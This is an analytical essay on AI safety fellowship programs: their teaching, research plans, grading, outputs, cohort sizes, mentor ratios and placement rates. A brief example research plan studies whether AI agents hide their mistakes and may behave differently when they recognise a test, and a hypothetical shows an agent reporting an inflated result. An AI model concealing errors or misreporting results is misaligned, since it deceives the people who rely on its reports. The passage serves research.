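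Programs can leave some technical teaching to existing tutorials and documentation. Fellows in interpretability praised the tutorials for interpretability software, and those who built model tests could use the documentation for Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Some fellows were happy to work out the rest by trial and error, while others would have liked pair programming or a technical mentor.

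Programs have begun to teach fellows how to use AI in their research. LASR Labs promises its January 2027 cohort "cutting-edge guidance on automating research workflows", along with workshops on writing, engineering and research. It hasn't published a syllabus.

In his 2025 call for applicants, Nanda strongly recommended using language models for the application task, because he wanted to see how applicants would really work. He supplied a file of about 600,000 tokens of papers, tutorials and source code to load into a model. Applicants remained responsible for the quality of their code and prose, and he said he would reject anything that read like careless AI writing.

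Other MATS mentors may be less welcoming of AI use. *MATS fellow selection* found signs that the summer 2026 process penalized applications with more AI-written text and recommended a more explicit policy. A program that teaches fellows to automate their work should probably tell applicants how much automation it will accept.

Advice about particular tools goes out of date quickly. Nanda recommended Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025, and a fellow who followed that advice today would be using an old model. Two more durable skills are describing an experiment precisely enough for an AI agent to run it, and checking the agent's results. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a model 20 points more honest. A fellow who doesn't read the code may miss that the agent tested the model on its training examples.

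If agents do more of the coding, fellows can also try more ideas in 12 weeks. Nanda thinks research taste takes a long time to acquire because researchers get poor feedback on their choices. Faster experiments would give fellows more feedback, as long as they ask why an idea failed before starting the next one.

### What goes into a research plan

MATS has traditionally asked for a research plan about halfway through the core phase. It told its summer 2024 fellows to write two to five pages, and let them use bullet points and submit one plan per team. Reviewers graded three parts out of 100 points.

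The *threat model* (20 points) describes a way AI could cause serious harm. Reviewers considered how important the problem was, how feasible it was to address, and how much attention it already got. The *theory of change* (40 points) explains how the project would reduce that harm, what it assumes, how it could fail, and whether publishing the work could be dangerous. The *planned activities* (40 points) need measurable outputs, realistic resources, a timeline, and some idea of what to do if the experiments don't work.

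Suppose Ruth has got into a 12-week program and wants to know whether AI agents admit their mistakes. Drawing on her job in payments, she might write a plan like this:

| Part | Ruth's plan |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Companies let AI agents handle money with little supervision. An agent that hides its mistakes could do a lot of damage before anyone notices. |
| Theory of change | Developers could run a cheap test before release and fix the models that fail. This assumes that an agent which hides a wrong refund would also hide worse mistakes. Agents may behave better if they recognize a test, so some tasks will be more realistic than others. |
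| Activities and outputs | Week 7: write 50 refund tasks in which agents often make an error and then discover it, and try them on two models. Weeks 8 and 9: if two readers agree on which agents admitted the error, test 14 more models. Weeks 10 to 12: write a paper and present it. If nearly all the agents admit their errors, publish the tasks and report that. |

A reviewer would probably question the assumption about worse mistakes. Ruth could then add ten higher-stakes tasks. Adding them would be easy in week seven but much harder after she had written the paper. But MATS promised the 2024 fellows feedback only by the end of the program. Fellows who got it in the last week could use it in an extension, but it came too late to improve the project they had just finished.

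Organizers could ask for a one-page plan in week two and return comments within a few days. The plan would contain less evidence than one written halfway through the program, but the fellow would still have time to change the research question.

### What the grades measure

Ten MATS alumni graded the winter 2023-24 plans, and the median grade was 76 out of 100. The grades counted toward extensions, but MATS told its summer 2024 fellows that the mentor's assessment was still the main factor. It also told them to assume their mentor would consider the plan.

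Many fellows also reused parts of the plan when they applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. That benefit is smaller now that MATS pays for extensions itself, but the milestone reviews may matter more.

The unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process, whose provenance is uncertain, gives a reason to be careful with the grades. Its page *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares plan grades with mentors' ratings in three cohorts (SRP and FRP are MATS's abbreviations for the plans). The correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 1 would mean that reviewers and mentors ranked fellows in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. Plan grades were almost unrelated to whether fellows later published, with correlations between -0.04 and 0.08.

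The apparent decline over the three cohorts could easily be chance, since each comparison covers fewer than 100 people. The low level is harder to dismiss as chance, and it means an organizer can learn very little from a fellow's plan grade about what her mentor thinks of her.

The grades may still be useful. Reviewers give 60 of the 100 points for the reasons behind a project, while a mentor may care more about how well the fellow carries it out. MATS has a good reason to consult both if reviewers notice something real that mentors overlook. But if the grades mostly depend on which reviewer read the plan, they make the extension decision more random. MATS could test this by having two reviewers grade each plan independently and comparing their grades.

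According to the analysis, the plans are worth keeping as a "forcing function", meaning that the deadline makes fellows think their project through. This seems right, because five to eight hours is not much time to spend on that, even if nobody calculates a score at the end.

Presentation scores are probably even less useful for comparing fellows. The winter talks scored about 86 out of 100, and the audience members who graded them included other fellows and MATS staff. The previous summer, MATS allotted 50 points for explaining the project and its findings, 30 for why it mattered and 20 for style. Fellows could present incomplete results, so someone whose experiment had failed could still do well. Those talks didn't count toward extensions, but MATS warned fellows that funders might be in the room.

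### Papers, reports and other required outputs

Programs differ in how finished the final work has to be:

| Program | During the program | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATS (2026) | A proposal or research plan | A poster at a symposium |
| LASR Labs | None advertised | A paper, submitted or released as a preprint |
| SPAR | A midterm report | A final report, with a Demo Day for presenting work |
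| OpenAI | None announced | A substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset |

LASR sets the hardest requirement, but a team with a disappointing result can still meet it by posting a preprint. The team must still write up all its work, which fellows at other programs often put off until an extension.

SPAR requires mentees to write two reports, according to its 2025 listing *Mentor*. The reports can describe a project that failed. They take up a larger share of the time of mentees who work fewer hours. If each report takes four hours, the two together use 12% of the time of someone who works five hours a week for three months, but 3% for someone who works 20 hours a week.

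OpenAI gives its fellows nearly 21 weeks and more choice about what to produce. A benchmark or dataset can be useful whatever the experiments show, so it is a less risky project than a paper that depends on a striking result. But if the only deadline is in February, a fellow who started in September could spend three months on a bad idea before having to show any work. Mentors will have to notice such problems sooner.

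### Discipline and caution

Deadlines help because a fellow can always run another control or rewrite the introduction. MATS staff also found during the spring 2024 extension that fellows tended to concentrate on hands-on tasks instead of managing the project.

Deadlines can also push fellows toward questions that are likely to yield results. Suppose Ruth can either test 16 models on refund tasks or try to find out why agents hide mistakes. The first project will almost certainly give her a table of results by week 12. The second could matter much more but has perhaps a one-in-four chance of working. If she needs a paper to finish the program, or a good milestone review to keep her income, she'll sensibly choose the first project.

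It's hard to say how often this happens. The winter 2023-24 fellows seem to have shifted toward publishable projects, but that doesn't show that milestones were the cause, because the previous cohort had the same two. Fellows also want papers for their careers, and some would choose safe questions even in a program without deadlines because employers count publications.

Nanda's program reduces the conflict by separating the two kinds of work. Trainees can try a risky idea during a two-week sprint and lose only two weeks if it fails. Those who continue write a paper, often starting from an idea that has shown some promise. Nanda says all his recent fellows have published at a leading conference. But trainees are also under pressure during the sprint, because they know he will use it to decide who stays.

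Organizers who can't run a training phase could let fellows finish with a clear account of why a promising idea failed, including the evidence that it failed and what another researcher should try instead. They would need to announce this in the first week, because fellows who learn of it in week ten will already have chosen a safer question.

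## How large a cohort should be

SPAR expects to take well over 500 fellows in its latest round, according to Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs it. Pivotal planned for about 25 in summer 2026. Pivotal could grow, since it turns away nearly all its applicants and could find more good ones, and SPAR could shrink by limiting each project to one fellow.

### The case for growing

Organizers turn away many people who could probably do the work. Rocket and colleagues thought the applicants MATS narrowly rejected in winter 2023-24 were strong enough that they preferred to fund one more fellow immediately rather than save the money for a later cohort. MATS's applicants increased from 429 that winter to 2,210 for summer 2026, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, a page of the unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions. The number of fellows only about doubled over the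 same period.

SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos thinks many of the additional applications are weaker, but the number of strong ones has also risen, though more slowly. SPAR tells rejected applicants that mentors often have more strong applicants than places, so the difference between those accepted and those rejected can be small. Organizers have a reason to soften rejections, but the claim fits the evidence from MATS, where applications predict little about how fellows will do. A program that can't rank its applicants precisely can admit somewhat more of them with little loss of quality.

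Many organizers also think the field needs people soon. Kairos used to estimate that its most promising participants would take one to three years to start having an impact, and worried that this might be too late. It now estimates five to nine months, though only for a select group (for SPAR, roughly the top tenth of fellows). Kairos attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which leads people to drop out of university or leave good jobs, so they may be starting sooner without being better prepared.

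A larger cohort can be worthwhile even if its average results are worse. If a program doubles from 60 fellows to 120 and the share who find safety jobs falls from 80% to 65%, the number who find them still rises from 48 to 78.

### The case for staying small

That example assumes employers have 30 more jobs to offer. If they had only 50 jobs in total, doubling the cohort would add two placements and leave 58 more fellows without a job. Employers would have more people to choose from, which has some value, but probably not enough to justify the expense.

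More fellows already finish programs than the field can easily hire. In its late 2025 interviews, MATS found that a lack of senior researchers who can supervise junior staff was making organizations extremely selective. Fellowships want these same senior researchers as mentors. A researcher who spends four hours a week with fellows may have less time to supervise a new employee, so larger cohorts could produce more job seekers while making it slightly harder to hire them. But a researcher who has worked with a fellow needs less time to decide whether to hire them and to train them afterward.

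Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest shortage was now of generalists who can run projects and organizations, rather than researchers. If so, another hundred places for research fellows may help less than a much smaller program for people who want to start projects or organizations. Kairos is nevertheless expanding SPAR, its research program, along with its programs for generalists.

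Ties between fellows also get weaker as a cohort grows. A Pivotal fellow who has lunch with a different person every working day would meet the whole cohort in about five weeks. In a cohort of 120, that would take 24 weeks, twice as long as the program. At SPAR, where fellows would have to meet by video, it would take about two years.

Large cohorts divide into smaller groups. A MATS fellow who works on biosecurity in London may know everyone in her office and her field well, but she is less likely to meet the interpretability researcher in Berkeley who could have solved her problem. Organizers can partly avoid this by running more cohorts instead of larger ones, as MATS has begun to do with its autumn program. But they then need mentors for each new cohort, and the additional graduates still need jobs.

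### MATS grew by adding mentors

MATS's first full-scale program, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. A year later, MATS had 60 fellows and 15 mentors. It had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025 (MATS, *Summer 2025*) and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its largest cohort so far (MATS, *Summer 2026*). The table also includes three winter cohorts, with figures from MATS's *Winter 2023*, Rocket and colleagues, and MATS's (2026) report on its winter symposium.

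| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022-23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 23 | 2.7 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | More than 50 | 1.7 or fewer |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, the number of MATS fellows doubled to 120, while the number of mentors rose almost sevenfold to 100. At the 2023 ratio of four fellows per mentor, those 100 mentors could have supervised 400 fellows.

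With more mentors per fellow, each mentor can do less. If every fellow gets two hours of a mentor's time a week, the median in winter 2023-24, the average mentor would have spent eight hours a week on fellows in summer 2023 and 2.4 hours in summer 2026. Someone with a demanding job at an AI company can agree to 2.4 hours much more easily than to eight.

The falling ratio doesn't show that fellows now get more attention. In the stream led by Anthropic researchers, dozens of people pitch projects, and a project can have co-mentors who attend meetings only when needed. If MATS counts all of these people as mentors, some of the 100 mentors may do very little mentoring. MATS hasn't published how much time mentors spent with recent cohorts.

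The average number of fellows per mentor can also be quite different from what a typical fellow experiences. If one mentor has five fellows and three others have one each, the average is two, but five of the eight fellows share a mentor with four others. In its account of how it chose mentors for winter 2024-25, MATS expected the median fellow to share a mentor with two others, compared with one the previous summer, even though the average ratio fell over the longer period.

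SPAR has grown faster than MATS. SPAR (2025) reported more than 160 fellows in spring 2025, and Kairos counted 309 fellows on 80 projects that fall, almost four per project. Kairos' *Head of SPAR*, a job advertisement, gives more than 400 fellows and 130 mentors per round, about three fellows per mentor. SPAR therefore also had to find many more mentors to grow, but its mentors still supervise groups.

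### What one more fellow costs a mentor

To make time for another fellow, 95% of MATS's winter 2023-24 mentors would have spent less time on their own projects, but only 20% would have spent less time with their other fellows. Most could have taken on another fellow, but they would have done less research.

Adding a fellow seems at first to take little of a mentor's time. Fellows communicated with their mentors for an average of three hours a week, and the median was slightly lower, so another fellow would have taken 20 to 30 hours of a mentor's time over ten weeks and done about 400 hours of research. A mentor who cares only about how much research gets done should take another fellow unless an hour of the mentor's work is worth more than 13 to 20 hours of the fellow's.

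That calculation leaves out the time mentors spend on applications. It also assumes that the fellow works on something the mentor wants done, but many winter mentors found the program had advanced their own agendas less than they had hoped. The fellow also spends some of the 400 hours learning things the mentor already knows. For a very productive researcher, 20 to 1 may not be a good rate.

Many researchers want to mentor fellows. For winter 2024-25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, while MATS expected to accept 80 fellows. Twelve advisors from AI companies, safety nonprofits, think tanks and funders rated the prospective mentors out of 10. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7, and some who scored between 5 and 7 to add variety to the research. It chose these cutoffs partly because they produced a cohort of about the right size.

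MATS was therefore short of mentors it rated highly, and perhaps of money, but not of people willing to mentor. It could have admitted almost three times as many fellows by accepting every mentor who applied. Instead it became more selective, accepting every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, according to Kidd. This is some evidence that MATS didn't grow by accepting worse mentors, at least through winter 2026. But it roughly doubled the number of mentors between winter and summer 2026, and it hasn't published how many applied for the summer.

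An organizer with limited places also has to decide how to divide fellows among mentors. Rocket and colleagues explain that MATS might give an experienced mentor a fourth fellow before giving a newcomer their first, but might choose the newcomer over giving the experienced mentor an eighth. The experienced mentor probably gives better advice, but the newcomer learns to supervise, which increases the supply of mentors for later cohorts.

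One winter mentor said that mentoring at MATS had put them three to six months ahead in learning to supervise. They planned to take two or three interns the following summer at CHAI, a research center for safe AI at UC Berkeley. Without MATS, they might have had the confidence to take only one or two. They thought this experience mattered more than the research their fellows had produced.

### Mentors who were recently fellows

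SPAR depends on this kind of growth, because recent MATS fellows can lead projects there. If 30 of the 120 fellows from one MATS cohort each led a SPAR project for three people, SPAR would gain 90 places without using any senior researcher's time.

Junior mentors will probably give worse advice. A mentor who finished a first paper last spring can teach someone to run experiments and write them up, but has seen few projects fail and may not recognize a bad question until the fellows have worked on it for two months. The mentor also has fewer contacts to introduce fellows to, and a reference from a recent fellow carries less weight than one from a well-known researcher. But junior mentors remember what confused them, and they may answer messages faster than the head of a research team.

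New mentors may also underestimate how long supervision takes. An older SPAR guide for mentors sets no strict limit on team size but advises against taking more fellows than they can properly supervise. Under the guide, mentors hold a weekly team meeting and meet each fellow every week or two. With three fellows, a one-hour team meeting and weekly half-hour individual meetings take two and a half hours a week, more than SPAR's two-hour minimum for mentors. Mentors who work only the minimum could meet each fellow every other week, but they would have only 15 minutes a week left to read fellows' work.

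Kairos seems aware of the problem and plans to hire research managers to support newer or less experienced mentors. These managers could help a mentor notice a stalled project, but they probably couldn't correct bad technical advice. SPAR could also test how much seniority matters by having reviewers grade its projects' final reports without knowing who the mentors were, then comparing the grades for junior and senior mentors' projects. The comparison would need to account for better-known mentors attracting stronger applicants.

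### Signs of strain

MATS's winter 2023-24 visits to Berkeley offices went less well because there were too many fellows for each host. The networking event that fellows rated highest was EA Global, a conference where they were presumably a small minority. An organizer with 60 fellows could send them to an office in groups of 20, but the hosts would then have to set aside three lunches instead of one and might reasonably decline.

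SPAR seems to have had too few staff for its size, a problem money can fix. Its job advertisement says the program has "outgrown the bandwidth currently available to it". Kairos, which runs SPAR and other programs, had only three employees in January 2026, just before a SPAR round with more than 400 fellows. It had 12 when it announced $50 million in new funding over two years from Coefficient Giving, and it wanted 18 by the end of the year. But hiring quickly has risks. One commenter on the announcement warned Kairos about scaling too fast and ending up with an organization it doesn't know how to steer.

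Anthropic has reported weaker results as its fellowship has grown. It first reported that over 80% of its early fellows had produced papers and over 40% had joined the company full-time. In its latest call for applicants, it gives these shares as over 65% and over 35%, for more than 200 fellows. If 50 of those were the early fellows, which is a guess, about 60% of the rest had produced papers and about a third had joined the company.

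The simplest explanation is that recent fellows have had less time to publish. Fellows who started in July 2026 were still in the program when Anthropic published its latest figures. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, another page of the unsigned MATS analysis, suggests that the effect can be large. By May 2026, 62% of the fellows whose latest cohort was summer 2024 had published something, compared with 14% of the winter 2026 cohort, which had finished in March. Anthropic also changed its wording from papers "produced" to work "published", and a fellow can write a paper without publishing it.

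The hiring rate could have fallen even if later fellows were just as good, because a company has only so many safety jobs to fill. The totals are also more impressive than the percentages. At least 130 Anthropic fellows have published work and at least 70 have joined the company, far more than a program for 10 to 15 people could have achieved.

MATS's placement rate has fallen too. When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 worked on AI safety. It now gives a figure of 75% for those who graduated before 2026. MATS had about 450 alumni by the end of 2025, about 180 of whom graduated that year. If the rate for the older group is still 80%, the rate for the 2025 graduates is about two-thirds.

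That could mean that the job market can't absorb larger cohorts, that people need more than a year to find a job, or that some of the older alumni have left the field since the first count. Rounding also matters, since a one-point change in the overall figure changes the estimate for 2025 graduates by about two and a half points. MATS could settle this by publishing the share of each cohort working in safety exactly one year after the core phase.

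### Whether fellows are getting better

Before the winter 2026 cohort, Kidd wrote in a public discussion that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. A critic who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, which has shared the Lighthaven site with MATS, replied that the median fellow had obviously been getting worse for several cohorts. The critic had assumed that MATS knew this and accepted it in order to grow. The critic also said that half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence by the time they finished a program.

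Kidd disputed this, saying that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). Kidd also said that measures of technical ability, including mentor ratings, had "consistently increased".

The critic was right that the acceptance rate proves little. If a program becomes a well-known route to highly paid jobs, more people will apply for the money and prestige, and the acceptance rate will fall even if the people who get in care less about safety. The critic also suspected that mentor ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted people who were good at machine learning, and MATS had become good at finding them.

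Kidd said this was basically correct. A growing number of mentors cared mainly about how well fellows carried out research, not how much they knew about AI safety strategy, and he considered that "a feature, not a bug". The two largely agreed about what had changed but disagreed about whether the field mostly needs people who run experiments well or people who can also judge which experiments would reduce the risk.

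Kidd pointed out that many of the technical mentors the critic admires also think fellows can learn strategy on the job. The critic agreed that people often can, but was very pessimistic about recruiting those who don't seem to care much about the risk. The critic argued that mentors' preferences partly reflect the needs of large employers, which have the most money and want many capable researchers but few leaders. Kidd expected demand for strategic knowledge to recover as AI took over more experimental work.

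A MATS mentor who joined the discussion complained instead that most posters at a recent symposium seemed to describe fairly shallow investigations, though the mentor acknowledged that deep work is hard to finish in three months. Even when mentors want fellows to spend time thinking, fellows' careers benefit more from a project that others can easily assess. For the next cohort, this mentor had chosen people who seemed happy to think without producing much. Each mentor can make this choice, so a larger program can offer this approach to some fellows without imposing it on everyone.

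The ratings in the unsigned analysis don't show the steady rise Kidd described:

| MATS cohort | Average mentor rating | Fellows rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 7.52 | 40% |

Kidd could have seen only the first three rows, and the third average is the lowest. But each rating combines skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission. If fellows had become better at the first two and worse at the others, the average could have stayed level, and Kidd and the critic could both be right. Mentors tend to give a fellow similar marks for everything, which would make such a shift harder to see.

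The two winter cohorts did better than the two summer ones. MATS planned for 80 fellows in winter 2024-25 and had 87 in winter 2026, compared with 98 in summer 2025, so smaller cohorts may have had stronger fellows or given each fellow more attention. Winter programs may also attract different people, and four cohorts are too few to tell these explanations apart. Mentor ratings of the cohort of 120 would be a better test, but mentors haven't rated it yet.

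Adding mentors can also change the average rating without any change in the fellows. In winter 2023-24, mentors at the companies that build the largest models rated their fellows' commitment to reducing AI risk at 7.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.0 from other mentors. MATS staff reported these figures in the comments on the retrospective and thought the company mentors were probably both stricter and more likely to have less committed fellows. If a later cohort had a larger share of company mentors, its average could fall for either reason.

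The critic asked whether MATS had broken the ratings down by mentor, which would remove much of this problem. Neel Nanda, for example, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, enough to compare his early ones with his recent ones. His standards have probably risen, so MATS could also give outside reviewers a mixture of early and recent fellows' work with the dates removed. To test the critic's claim about existential risk, MATS could ask every fellow to write a page on how AI might cause a catastrophe, and have the reviewers grade these pages too.
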